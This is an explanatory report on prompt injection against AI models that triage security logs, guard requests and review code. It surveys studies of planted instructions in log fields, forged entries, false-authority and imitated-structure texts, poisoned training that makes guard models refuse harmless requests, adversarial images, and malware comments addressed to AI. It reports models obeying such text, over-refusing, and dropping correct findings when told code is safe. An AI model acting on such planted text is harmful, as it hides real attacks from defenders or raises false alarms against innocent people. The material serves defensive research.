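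LevelBlue at first withheld the vendor's name. Its 2026 follow-up, *Scenario 3*, identifies Microsoft and reports that the Microsoft Security Response Center decided the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing. That decision is reasonable if the question is whether a long username harms Windows, since the login fails either way. The harm comes later, when another program passes the username to a model. Enforcing the username length limit would have made this attack harder, but it would not have prevented attacks through web requests, because the standard Neaves cites sets no maximum length for browser identifiers.

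LevelBlue did not name the models, and it published one response for each example instead of a success rate. The models' only instructions were two sentences telling them to help analysts and summarise logs. A commercial product with better safeguards might have ignored the text. The finding about the length of the Windows fields doesn't depend on the model.

### Why the model may treat evidence as an instruction

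An analyst who found a command in a username would not carry it out, but a language model might. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares the problem with SQL injection, a much older one. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote it.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a command into a form on a website, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as data, even if it contains part of a command.

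Language models have no strict separation between instructions and data. They handle all their input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can put markers around the log entry or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction hidden in the entry, but it still may.

David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. It advises developers to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, mainly with ordinary code that limits what the system can do. It warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. If an organisation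 can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* described this as still the prevailing view among security researchers.

Many attempts fail, even though no defense is guaranteed to stop them. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 attack texts in cloud logs and tried each one five times on eight models acting as debugging agents. Under one set of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, ran it in 86.2% of trials. When the models were told not to carry out any fixes, most never ran the command, but Llama still did in 30% of trials. Zero successes in 160 trials is good evidence that a model resists those 32 texts, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep rewriting the text until it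 works. Pandey and Bhujang found that success also varies a great deal with the type of text.

A triage model can't ignore text written by outsiders, because that text is often the evidence. It has to examine any instructions hidden in the text without following them. Ideally, it would recognise an instruction hidden in a browser's name as a sign of an attack, since ordinary visitors have no reason to address an AI there.

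### "The blind sentinel": ten logs and one poisoned entry

When an attack of this kind fails, either the text never reached the model or the model read it and didn't comply. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* separates the two. Its first round of tests couldn't tell them apart, so a second round also recorded the retrieval rate, the share of runs in which the search program put the poisoned entry into the model's input. Obedience can then be defined as the share of *those* runs in which the model followed the instruction, which gives

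success rate = retrieval rate × obedience

Suppose an attack succeeds in 6% of runs. The search may have found the attacker's entry in every run and the model followed its instructions in 6% of them, or the search may have found the entry in only 10% of runs and the model followed its instructions in 60% of those. The second model is far more dangerous, because a slightly different question from the analyst could make the search find the entry more often.

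The tests used a summariser that ran on local hardware and searched a store of network logs. In each run, it had to write a short summary of the past day's login anomalies and directory traversal (attempts to reach files outside the public part of a website). The attacker's text was in a browser identifier, and the attack succeeded if the summary gave the attacker's email address as the contact for the incident.

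The attack was tested on five small models, all free to download and first released in 2023 or 2024: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini. Each model was given stores of 10, 50 and 100 logs. Each store contained a single poisoned entry, several copies of one, or an entry disguised in the vocabulary of a security alert. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), but the success rate varied widely across the nine combinations of store size and poisoning method.

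| Logs in the store | Poisoned entry | Did it reach the model? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single | Yes | 60.4% |
| 10 | Disguised | Yes | 55.6% |
| 10 | Repeated | In every run | 13.6% |
| 50 | Single | In every run | 0% |
| 50 | Disguised | Never | 0% |
| 50 | Repeated | In at least some runs | 14.0% |
| 100 | Single | Never | 0% |
| 100 | Disguised | In every run | 0% |
| 100 | Repeated | In every run | 1.2% |

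Four conditions had a success rate of zero. In two of them, the search never retrieved the poisoned entry, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have obeyed it. In the other two, every model received the text in every run, but none produced the attacker's address. Reporting only success rates would make all four conditions look equally safe.

The two most successful conditions, both with ten logs, account for about 290 of the 362 successes, probably because each batch contained little text besides the poisoned entry. Small batches are common, occurring in quiet periods, in small organisations and whenever an analyst narrows a search to a few suspicious events. A triage model that receives one alert at a time has an even smaller batch, so the ten-log results may be a better guide to triage than the overall success rate of 16.1%.

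Repeating the entry made the attack much less successful with ten logs. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models may have treated the copies as noise. With 50 logs, however, repetition was the only method that worked at all, mostly because of Mistral 7B, which followed the attacker's instructions in 44% of those runs.

The attack's average success rate across all nine conditions ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen gave the attacker's address in every run with ten logs and a single or disguised entry. A model that is bad at following instructions will also tend not to follow an attacker's, so Phi-3 Mini's low score doesn't necessarily make it the safest choice.

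The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. The search found the disguised entry every time among 100 logs and never among 50, which is odd if more logs make an entry harder to find. A likely explanation is that each condition reused the same question and stored logs, so repeating a run could hardly change what the search returned. The experiment may therefore provide only nine observations of retrieval.

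The models are also far behind those available in late 2026, although some organisations still prefer small local models to save money or keep sensitive logs in-house. The test measured whether a summary repeated a planted address, not whether it hid an attack. In both examples of a successful attack that Emerging Evaluations Project quotes, the model still warned of a critical anomaly.

### Which fields survive in a real pipeline

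All of these experiments used synthetic logs, a small test system or a few hand-picked examples. A large company's pipeline has many more stages at which text can be lost. For *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster presented at DEF CON in August 2026, Seymour, who works at the software company Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that reach a production SIEM. Seymour then tested whether text in each field reached the AI agents built on top of the SIEM and changed their behaviour.

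Seymour's abstract lists the practical consequences as suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that never finish and tool calls directed by the attacker. It does not say which fields carried the attacker's text through the pipeline, which agents the attacks worked on or how often they worked. AI Village, which hosted the session, adds poster files to its website as authors submit them. The abstract alone is evidence that attackers' text can pass through a production pipeline, but it doesn't help a defender decide which fields to worry about first.

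*The Weight of Evidence*, a poster from the same session by Wilson, a researcher at Microsoft, covers the last stage. Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict, and the agent's reasoning remained coherent, so an analyst reading the explanation would have had little reason to doubt it. This abstract gives no rates either.

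Organisations can test whether an attacker's text would reach the model by sending a harmless, distinctive string through each field that outsiders control, then looking for it in the exact input that the model receives. If the string is missing, attackers can't currently reach the model through that field, but a later change to the parser, the length limit or the search could open it.

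## Making a model report an attack that did not happen

An attacker can use text that reaches a triage model to raise a false alarm. A single convincing false alarm can send investigators to the wrong machine or put an innocent employee under suspicion, whereas a flood of decoys relies on volume. The attacker can forge evidence, plant instructions for the model, or alter harmless content until a classifier misclassifies it as dangerous.

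| Route | What the attacker supplies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forged evidence | A record of something that never happened | The model reads the record correctly, but the record is false |
| Planted instructions | Text in a log field telling the model to escalate, or to blame a certain machine | The model obeys text that it should only examine |
| Altered content | A harmless message or image with small, calculated changes | The classifier misreads the content |

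Each route needs its own defence. A model that never obeyed a planted instruction would still believe a well-made forgery.

### Forged evidence

Many programs log each event on one line, including whatever username the visitor typed. If the program doesn't remove line breaks, the visitor can type a name, a line break and then a second line in the log's own format, which looks like any other entry. For example, the visitor could add a false record of the finance director's account exporting the customer database at three in the morning.

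This trick is much older than language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns in *Log Forging* that false entries can cover an attacker's tracks, implicate another party or distort statistics drawn from the log. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives a 2006 example in which a toolkit for taking PayPal payments let outsiders add false payments to its log through ordinary web requests.

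A triage model that escalates the forged export has followed its operator's instructions and drawn the obvious conclusion from the record. The attacker didn't need a jailbreak, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none, because the forged line contains only a false statement. The decoys that Stick sent to Snort in 2001 worked the same way.

MITRE advises developers to validate outsiders' text before writing it to a log. This stops the line-break trick, but it checks only the form of the text. An attacker who controls a machine that sends its own logs to the SIEM can still report anything in the correct format. *NLLog* (2026) describes a detector that rewrites log entries in plain language before looking for anomalies. The paper assumes that the logs are trustworthy and leaves defence against fabricated entries to other measures, such as integrity checks and comparison with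 records from other machines.

Comparing records should help a triage model a great deal. A real export would also leave traces in the database's own log and in the network traffic, which the attacker may be unable to forge. If neither shows any trace of it, the alert is probably false. But the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed real attacks through similar reasoning, because they took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. An empty search is evidence only if the event would have left a record in the place searched, so the model needs to know what each system logs and whether it was logging at the time.

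It's unclear how often triage models treat forged records as real. Wilson's test with altered evidence comes closest to an answer, but the paper's abstract gives no rates.

### Planted instructions and LogInject

In LevelBlue's payroll example, a planted instruction made the model attribute a real failed login to the wrong computer. LevelBlue also warns that attackers could make a model report events that never happened, though its published examples only change the details of real events.

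In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (July 2026), Karanjai, Lu and colleagues describe a much larger test called LogInject. Of its 12,847 log entries, 2,569 (20%) carry text meant to manipulate the model. The researchers ran the test on three production models, which the abstract doesn't name. The manipulations aimed to conceal the attacker's activity, generate false positives, extract information or hijack the output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, and up to 88.2%.

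The abstract does not report a separate success rate for generating false positives. The 83.4% figure is an average over four objectives, so the rate for false positives alone could be much higher or lower.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found similar differences in a related field, compliance documents written by language models. When the attacker's text was in a source document, the closest equivalent to a log field, attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time on average. Attempts to override the model's task succeeded 37% of the time. Falsification was the most successful kind of attack, ahead of suppression, which suggests that models may add a false statement more readily than they omit a true one. But getting a model to falsify an entry in a compliance document is probably easier than getting it to invent an attack, so the result is only weak evidence about security alerts.

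LogInject's average is also far above the 16.1% that Emerging Evaluations Project measured on five small open models. The two tests used different models, texts and objectives, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often these attacks would work in a particular SOC.

Karanjai and colleagues also split the attacker's text across several log entries, a technique they call Context Stitching. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds only harmless-looking fragments, but the model processes the entries together and can combine them. The attack worked 76.4% of the time, so splitting the text did little to reduce its success.

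In tests, three layered defences together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. The defences were input filtering, prompt hardening (wording the operator's instructions to resist interference) and output validation.

That is a low rate for a single attempt, but someone who wants a false alarm can try many times, often at the cost of one web request each. If every attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

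1 − (1 − 0.084)^10 ≈ 58%

With 27 attempts, it would be about 91%. In practice, attempts with the same wording probably succeed or fail together, so the attacker would have to vary the wording. An attacker trying to hide a real attack can experiment less, because each failure may produce an alert about that attack.

Output validation looks especially useful against false alarms, because ordinary code can compare the model's summary with the original record. In LevelBlue's example, a program could have checked the computer named in the summary against the one Windows had recorded. It would have needed to compare the right fields, because the payroll computer's name did appear in the log entry, inside the username the attacker had typed.

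An attacker may not even have to ask for an alert, since Cloudflare found that heavy reassurance can itself raise a model's suspicion.

### Making safeguards reject harmless requests

Many AI services pass each request through a safeguard, often a separate guard model that labels the request safe or unsafe. Most research on attacking safeguards is about getting harmful requests past them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, instead made safeguards reject legitimate requests, which denies people the service.

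In the main scenario, the attacker adds a short string to the template that a user's software wraps around every request. The attacker might do this through a software flaw or by publishing a template that includes the string. To find the string, a program starts with an openly harmful sentence that the guard model rejects. It then swaps and deletes words, keeping versions that still cause rejections but are shorter and less obviously harmful. The final string often means nothing to a human reader. Strings averaging 30 characters and made only of English words caused Meta's Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of harmless requests.

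An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can calculate which word changes are most likely to help the attack. Without the weights, the attacker has to send queries and learn from the answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried poisoned training, in which the attacker slips examples of unnecessary refusals into the data used to adjust a model. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model rejected. In the first two columns, the string was at the end of the request. A dash means Zhang and colleagues reported no result.

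| Model | Attacker has the weights | Attacker can only send queries | Poisoned training with a trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | – |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 99.9% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 52.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 15.5% | 12.5% |

The poisoned training needed only 20 examples, and the trigger was an ordinary sentence asking the model to follow the instruction. With ten examples and no trigger, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons more, but they didn't test this. GPT-4o is also not usually considered a reasoning model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

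When the string appeared at a random place in the request, the attack's success rate fell to 83.5% on Llama Guard 3 and 53.5% on the first Llama Guard. The attack was also weaker on long requests, which suggests that a string in a large batch of logs might succeed less often than in the headline results.

Zhang and colleagues tested two published defences against the attack. One makes random changes to a request before checking it, and the other adds a protective text optimised in advance. Both reduced the attack's success but made the safeguards work less well. With the protective text, and with one form of random change, the guard models caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack.

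Getting a string into another person's template is difficult. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require it. The attacker makes small changes to harmless pictures, such as landscapes or pets, and posts them online. When someone uploads one to an AI service, the guard model rejects the request.

The attacker can't know what people will ask about a picture, so the changes have to work with almost any question. Shi and colleagues achieved this by moving the guard model's internal representation of the picture towards those of many unsafe images at once. The attack worked 38% of the time with one unsafe image to imitate and 85% with 100.

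The tests used 200 altered pictures and four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. With the larger of two limits on how much each pixel could change, the attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on realistic requests. The attacker could also choose which offence the model reported. When the target was violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision applied that label 80.6% of the time. If a service reports users to the authorities, a false label like this could do more damage than a refusal. Smoothing was the most effective of three common image-processing defences, but it cut the success rate only from 78.4% to 61.4%.

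The attack needs the guard model's weights, and pictures made for one model fooled the others at most 3.7% of the time, so a service that keeps its guard model private is much safer from this method. The guard models almost never flagged unaltered pictures, but Shi and colleagues had first filtered out pictures and questions that caused false alarms. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) cautions that the near-zero rate therefore doesn't show how often the models block harmless requests in normal use.

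Neither experiment involved a security monitor. An attacker who put one of Zhang and colleagues' strings in a browser identifier would most likely trigger an alert about their own request. To cast suspicion on someone else, the attacker would need content that other people pass on, such as a forwarded email or a shared picture, or a model that judges several people's records together.

### Over-defence

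Some false alarms happen without an attacker. A detector that screens a model's incoming text for planted instructions can learn the vocabulary of attacks without learning to recognise an actual attempt. It can then flag harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a question about how prompt injection works. Researchers call this over-defence.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, an early test of whether guard models flag harmless text as an attack. It consists of 339 harmless sentences written by language models, each containing one, two or three words that are much more common in injection attacks than in ordinary requests. Several newer guard models do fairly well on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one such word and 2.65% of those with three. Another guard model, Granite, flagged 1.77% and 10.62%, respectively.

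*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) made the harmless text more realistic by fitting it to six applications, including shopping, travel and programming assistants. Each attack in the test starts with an ordinary request, changes the subject and then asks for something harmful. The harmless examples have the same structure, with trigger words in the middle, but end with another ordinary request. For example, a traveller might ask for flights to Los Angeles and then for ones without layovers.

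Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged almost every harmless example in five of the six applications. A detector from ProtectAI flagged between 27% and 82% of them, depending on the application. GPT-4o, which Kholkar and Ahuja asked to act as a detector, flagged 3% to 13% of the harmless examples and missed 7% to 16% of the attacks. It may have had an advantage because it had also helped to write the examples.

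Two of their other results are hard to believe. In five applications, the detector released with *InjecGuard* flagged at least 98% of the harmless examples and missed at least 98% of the attacks, so reversing its answers would have made at least 98% of them correct. A detector called Fmops flagged nothing, but Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that an Fmops detector flagged every sample of harmless software documentation. Swapped labels for "safe" and "attack" could explain the Fmops result and most of the *InjecGuard* one, but this is a guess.

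Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detectors, called CaptureGuard, on examples like those in the test. In the three applications covered by the training, the detectors flagged at most 2.05% of harmless examples and missed at most 0.15% of attacks. But on NotInject, where every sentence is harmless, CaptureGuard was only 79% accurate, which means it raised a false alarm on about one sentence in five.

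Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. Their best detector, a small language model trained for the task, had an F1 score of 0.988 on an ordinary test. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. But the same detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts as attacks. These prompts came from public collections and were about security, instructions and AI.

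Making the detector less sensitive didn't solve the problem, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. One version gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to about a third of all 1,472 harmless prompts, which included 600 written specially for the test. No setting kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging 10% or less of the public prompts, and the lowest average Shire and Kim reached was 22.6%. Training on more harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts, but left many on the public ones. A simple list of suspicious words and patterns flagged 23% of the harmless prompts, though it caught only 3.5% of attacks.

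These tests concentrate on difficult cases, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. But much of what a SOC reads is difficult in the same way, including vulnerability descriptions, analysts' notes and records of real attacks, many of which contain commands but no instructions to an AI. The format of logs may also increase false alarms. Shire and Kim put harmless prompts into JSON (a structured format also common in logs), padded them with other text or gave them an official-looking opening. The three detectors they had trained flagged 78% to 81% of these prompts.

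Liu's results are more encouraging, because some newer detectors raised almost no false alarms on structured data. Liu ran fifteen detectors on harmless data that AI agents receive from their tools, such as bank transactions, calendar entries and customer orders. The data came from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table shows five of the detectors, and its last column gives the share of injections each one caught in each set when its sensitivity was set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless items.

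| Detector | False alarms on ordinary text | False alarms on AgentDojo data | False alarms on τ-bench data | Injections caught (AgentDojo / τ-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% / 10.1% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% / 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% |
| Prismor (2026) | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% / 15.2% |
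| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% / 100.0% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's data cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks it caught, so the format caused some of the false alarms. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on structured data with planted instructions, did best on both sets, even though Liu found none of the sets' attack texts in the training data he checked.

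A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text was a poor predictor of its rate on agent data, but its rate on one set of agent data predicted its rate on the other well. An organisation can therefore learn a lot by running a detector on a sample of its own harmless records. Neither Liu's test nor the other over-defence benchmarks described here used security logs, so a SOC can't assume that the best detector in the table would also be best for its telemetry.

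Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high if the detector screens everything. A monitor that reads 1,000,000 records a day would produce about 10,000 false flags, while one that screens only the 4,500 daily alerts in the SANS example would produce about 45. Using several detectors and acting on a flag from any of them raises the false-alarm rate. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that the combined rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because different detectors tended to flag different harmless texts.

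Liu describes systems that drop the text a detector flags, so the agent never reads it. In a SOC, an attacker could use this to hide a real attack by making its record look like prompt injection. Sending every flagged record to an analyst avoids that problem, but it lets anyone who knows a few words that trigger the detector create work for the team.

### Why researchers know less about false alarms than suppression

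Over-defence tests have produced many figures on accidental false alarms, but there is much less evidence on attackers who deliberately make a triage model report an attack. LevelBlue published a few examples without success rates, and LogInject's average combines this objective with three others. Pandey and Bhujang focused their log experiments on suppression. Researchers have measured deliberate false alarms more carefully in safeguards for chatbots and image services, but Shi and colleagues still described the threat there as underexplored in 2026.

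One likely reason is that much of this research grew out of work on jailbreaks, where failure means letting something harmful through. Developers who concentrate on preventing that may make false alerts easier to cause. Zhang and colleagues' attack made the first Llama Guard block 75.5% of harmless requests, the second 89.5% and the third 93.2%, averaged over the seven settings in which they had the models' weights. They attribute the trend to developers' lack of attention to false positives. But these are three versions of a single product, and other differences between them could also explain the increase.

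## Making a model dismiss a real attack

Intruders can use the same log fields to trigger false alerts or to hide real attacks. To hide an attack, they can try to plant text that makes the evidence seem harmless, or surround the evidence with so much harmless material that the model misses it.

### Four kinds of hostile text in a log

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often hostile text makes a model suppress an attack, with a separate rate for each kind of text, task and defence. For each test, they generated 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords, and data smuggled out in DNS queries. A program added hostile text to each of those 120 logs, in one randomly chosen field that an outsider could fill.

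The text took one of four forms:

- A blunt override tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and call the log harmless.
- False authority makes the same request in the name of someone senior, such as the SOC's administrator.
- Imitated structure copies the markers that software puts around a log, so that the entry seems to end early and a finished verdict of "benign" seems to follow.
- Fake encoding puts a prefix in front of the command to make it look like computer-encoded text, which might confuse a filter that looks for known phrases.

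GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang ran each test with no defence and with each of three simple defences. For marked fields, they wrapped each field in named tags and told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. The keyword filter also replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. Restricted output left the phrases in but forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared sentences.

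Four texts, three tasks and four levels of defence make 48 conditions. The table gives the share of the 120 malicious logs on which the attack succeeded. It leaves out fake encoding, which never worked.

| Text | Task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt override | Label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blunt override | Summary | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
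| Blunt override | Recommendation | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| False authority | Label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority | Recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure | Label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure | Summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure | Recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Blunt overrides never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers specifically train models to resist the well-known phrase these overrides use. The fake encoding result doesn't show what would happen with text that really was encoded, because the command stayed in plain text behind its prefix.

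In these failures, GPT-4o mini didn't label any malicious logs harmless, so it could recognise the attacks. The 68% suppression rate for false authority (82 of 120 logs) must therefore come mostly from the text. The margin of error on the main figures is 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Every log went straight into the model's input, so all the rates apply only to text that has already got through the parser and any search.

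### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Attacks that imitated structure changed 17% of labels but corrupted 96% of summaries. The model only has to choose one label for a log, and the traces of an SQL injection attempt point strongly to "malicious". A summary also depends on which details the model includes and how it expresses doubt, and hostile text can influence any of these choices.

Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act, without openly calling the log harmless. A program that checked summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss most of them. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels among these summaries, but that count may be too low, because the one summary they quote describes an obvious SQL injection attempt as "routine application traffic" and says that it was classified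 as benign.

The scoring also counted a softened summary as a success for the attacker, but not a label downgraded from "malicious" to "suspicious". This difference explains little of the gap, because such downgrades affected less than 8% of logs in every labelling condition.

With no defence, false authority worked on 68% of labels and 49% of summaries, although summaries were more vulnerable to some other texts. This may be because a senior colleague's supposed verdict directly answers the labelling question, whereas a fake end to the log changes which text seems to need summarising.

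### What the defences achieved

With no defence, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time, averaged over all texts and tasks. Marking the fields cut this average to 17.3%, adding the keyword filter cut it to 13.2%, and restricting the output cut it to 11.8%.

The averages make the model look safer than it was, because half of the attack texts hardly ever worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average success rate fell from about 50% to about 24%. An attacker who knew the best text for each task would have succeeded 39% to 96% of the time with no defence, and 20% to 38% of the time with restricted output.

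Restricting the output didn't solve the problem because it takes effect after the model has read the hostile text. It stops the model from writing a misleading paragraph, but the model can still choose "benign" from the list. In attacks using false authority, 33% of labels were wrong with restricted output, compared with 15% when marked fields were the only protection. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having few answers to choose from pushes the model towards "benign" in doubtful cases, but they didn't test this.

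The keyword filter worked best on summaries attacked with imitated structure, where it helped cut the success rate from 75% to 27%, but it removes only phrases on its list. The published results also cover only malicious logs, so they don't show whether any of the defences made the model flag more harmless logs.

Even a high success rate on single logs may not hide a whole intrusion. One wrong verdict is enough for a false alarm, but an intruder whose activity causes five alerts needs the model to dismiss all five. If each dismissal were independent, the chance would be

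0.68^5 ≈ 15%

with no defence, and 0.33^5, or about 0.4%, with restricted output. In practice, the same wording will often work on all five alerts or on none. A summary that covers all five is also a single target, which is another reason for a SOC to worry more about summaries than about labels.

### Reassuring comments in malicious scripts

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and uses language models to help find abusive ones. In March 2026, its researchers discovered a script containing thousands of repeated comments, in several languages, written to convince an AI that the code was safe. Comments are notes in a program that the computer ignores when it runs the code.

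For Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the researchers added similar notices to 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Seven models judged the scripts in 18,400 calls. The study describes three of the models as "frontier" and four as cheaper and faster, but names none of them.

On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. When comments made up less than 1% of the file, detection fell to 53.3%. When they made up more than 25%, it rose to 99%. Cloudflare concludes that a few reassuring comments can make a model more likely to label a script benign, but that a large number of them looks like fraud.

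File size had a much larger effect. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, with or without the notices. The largest scripts were mostly legitimate library code, which developers routinely bundle with their own, and contained only a few malicious lines.

File size may also explain much of the pattern that Cloudflare attributes to the share of comments. If each comment takes up 100 bytes, 20 comments make up less than 1% of a script only if the script is larger than 200 KB, and 1,000 comments make up more than 25% only if it is smaller than 400 KB. The group with a low share of comments therefore contains more large scripts, which the models often missed anyway, while the group with a high share contains small scripts, which the models almost always caught.

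Results for the same model on the same scripts are better evidence that the notices had an effect. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without notices and 67% after the researchers added up to 20. With 1,000 notices, another cheap model detected 91%, and a frontier model's rate rose from 67% to 76%. So the notices can lower detection by some models and raise it for others. One model also treated Russian comments as a sign of manipulation, which raised its detection rate by 14 percentage points.

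### Persuasion and dilution

Cloudflare's results show two ways to hide an attack from a model. Persuasion adds text that leads the model to misjudge the evidence, while dilution adds so much ordinary material that the model misses the evidence. Dilution was far more effective in this study, and because it needs no hostile text, a filter that looks for planted instructions would not detect it.

The figure for the largest files overstates how easily models miss malicious code in their input. The seven models could accept between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of code, so none could take in a whole file of more than 3 MB. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts, and may have cut out some of the malicious lines. They say that models also missed malicious code that did fit, but don't give a separate rate for those cases. A defender can get around the length limit by dividing a file into parts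 and checking each one, but the model may still miss a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones.

Diluting the evidence of an attack with other logs can also weaken a planted instruction meant to make the model dismiss the attack. In *The blind sentinel*, for example, a single planted instruction often worked among ten logs but never among 50.

Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so a model that flagged every file full of notices would have scored perfectly, even if it would also have flagged files from honest developers who had written too much documentation for AI tools. The researchers also used a program to insert the notices, which may have made them less convincing than text written for a particular script.

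### Hostile text in real malware

Since at least 2025, malware writers have tried to persuade AI models to dismiss malicious code. In June of that year, someone uploaded a half-finished malicious program named Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained text telling any AI to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The same kind of blunt override also failed to change any of GPT-4o mini's labels. The researchers could only guess why the malware's author had included the text.

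Later examples are more numerous. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces such texts through 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment falsely claiming that the script only generates prime numbers. Within 15 months, at least four other actors had copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks.

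Attackers copy these texts because adding them takes almost no effort, even though they often fail. In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

Dilution has also appeared in real attacks. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, a Japanese news report, describes a malicious software package that repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times. The repetition was meant to use up the model's input limit before the model reached the harmful code. In another campaign, a package instructed the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

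Fetterman points out that text aimed at a language model has to be readable, so defenders can always look for it. This helps when the text openly addresses an AI. But a false technical claim in a comment can look like any other programmer's note, and searching for suspicious phrases won't find it.

### Tests on newer models

Neither Pandey and Bhujang's experiments nor Cloudflare's can show how a frontier model of late 2026 would respond. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new. Cloudflare did not name the models it tested, so nobody can match the results to a product or repeat the test on its successor. Both studies also used only texts prepared in advance.

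The best evidence on newer models comes from code review, where a model checks a program for security flaws. As with logs, the suspect can write part of what the model reads. These tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026 either, but some come much closer.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with known flaws. The models judged each file twice, once after a neutral request and once after being told that the code was free of the flaw. GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell the most, from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 97.4% to 75.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 95.7% to 88.8%. But GPT-4o mini had also flagged 96.8% of the repaired files when asked neutrally, so even without the false statement it barely distinguished flawed files from repaired ones.

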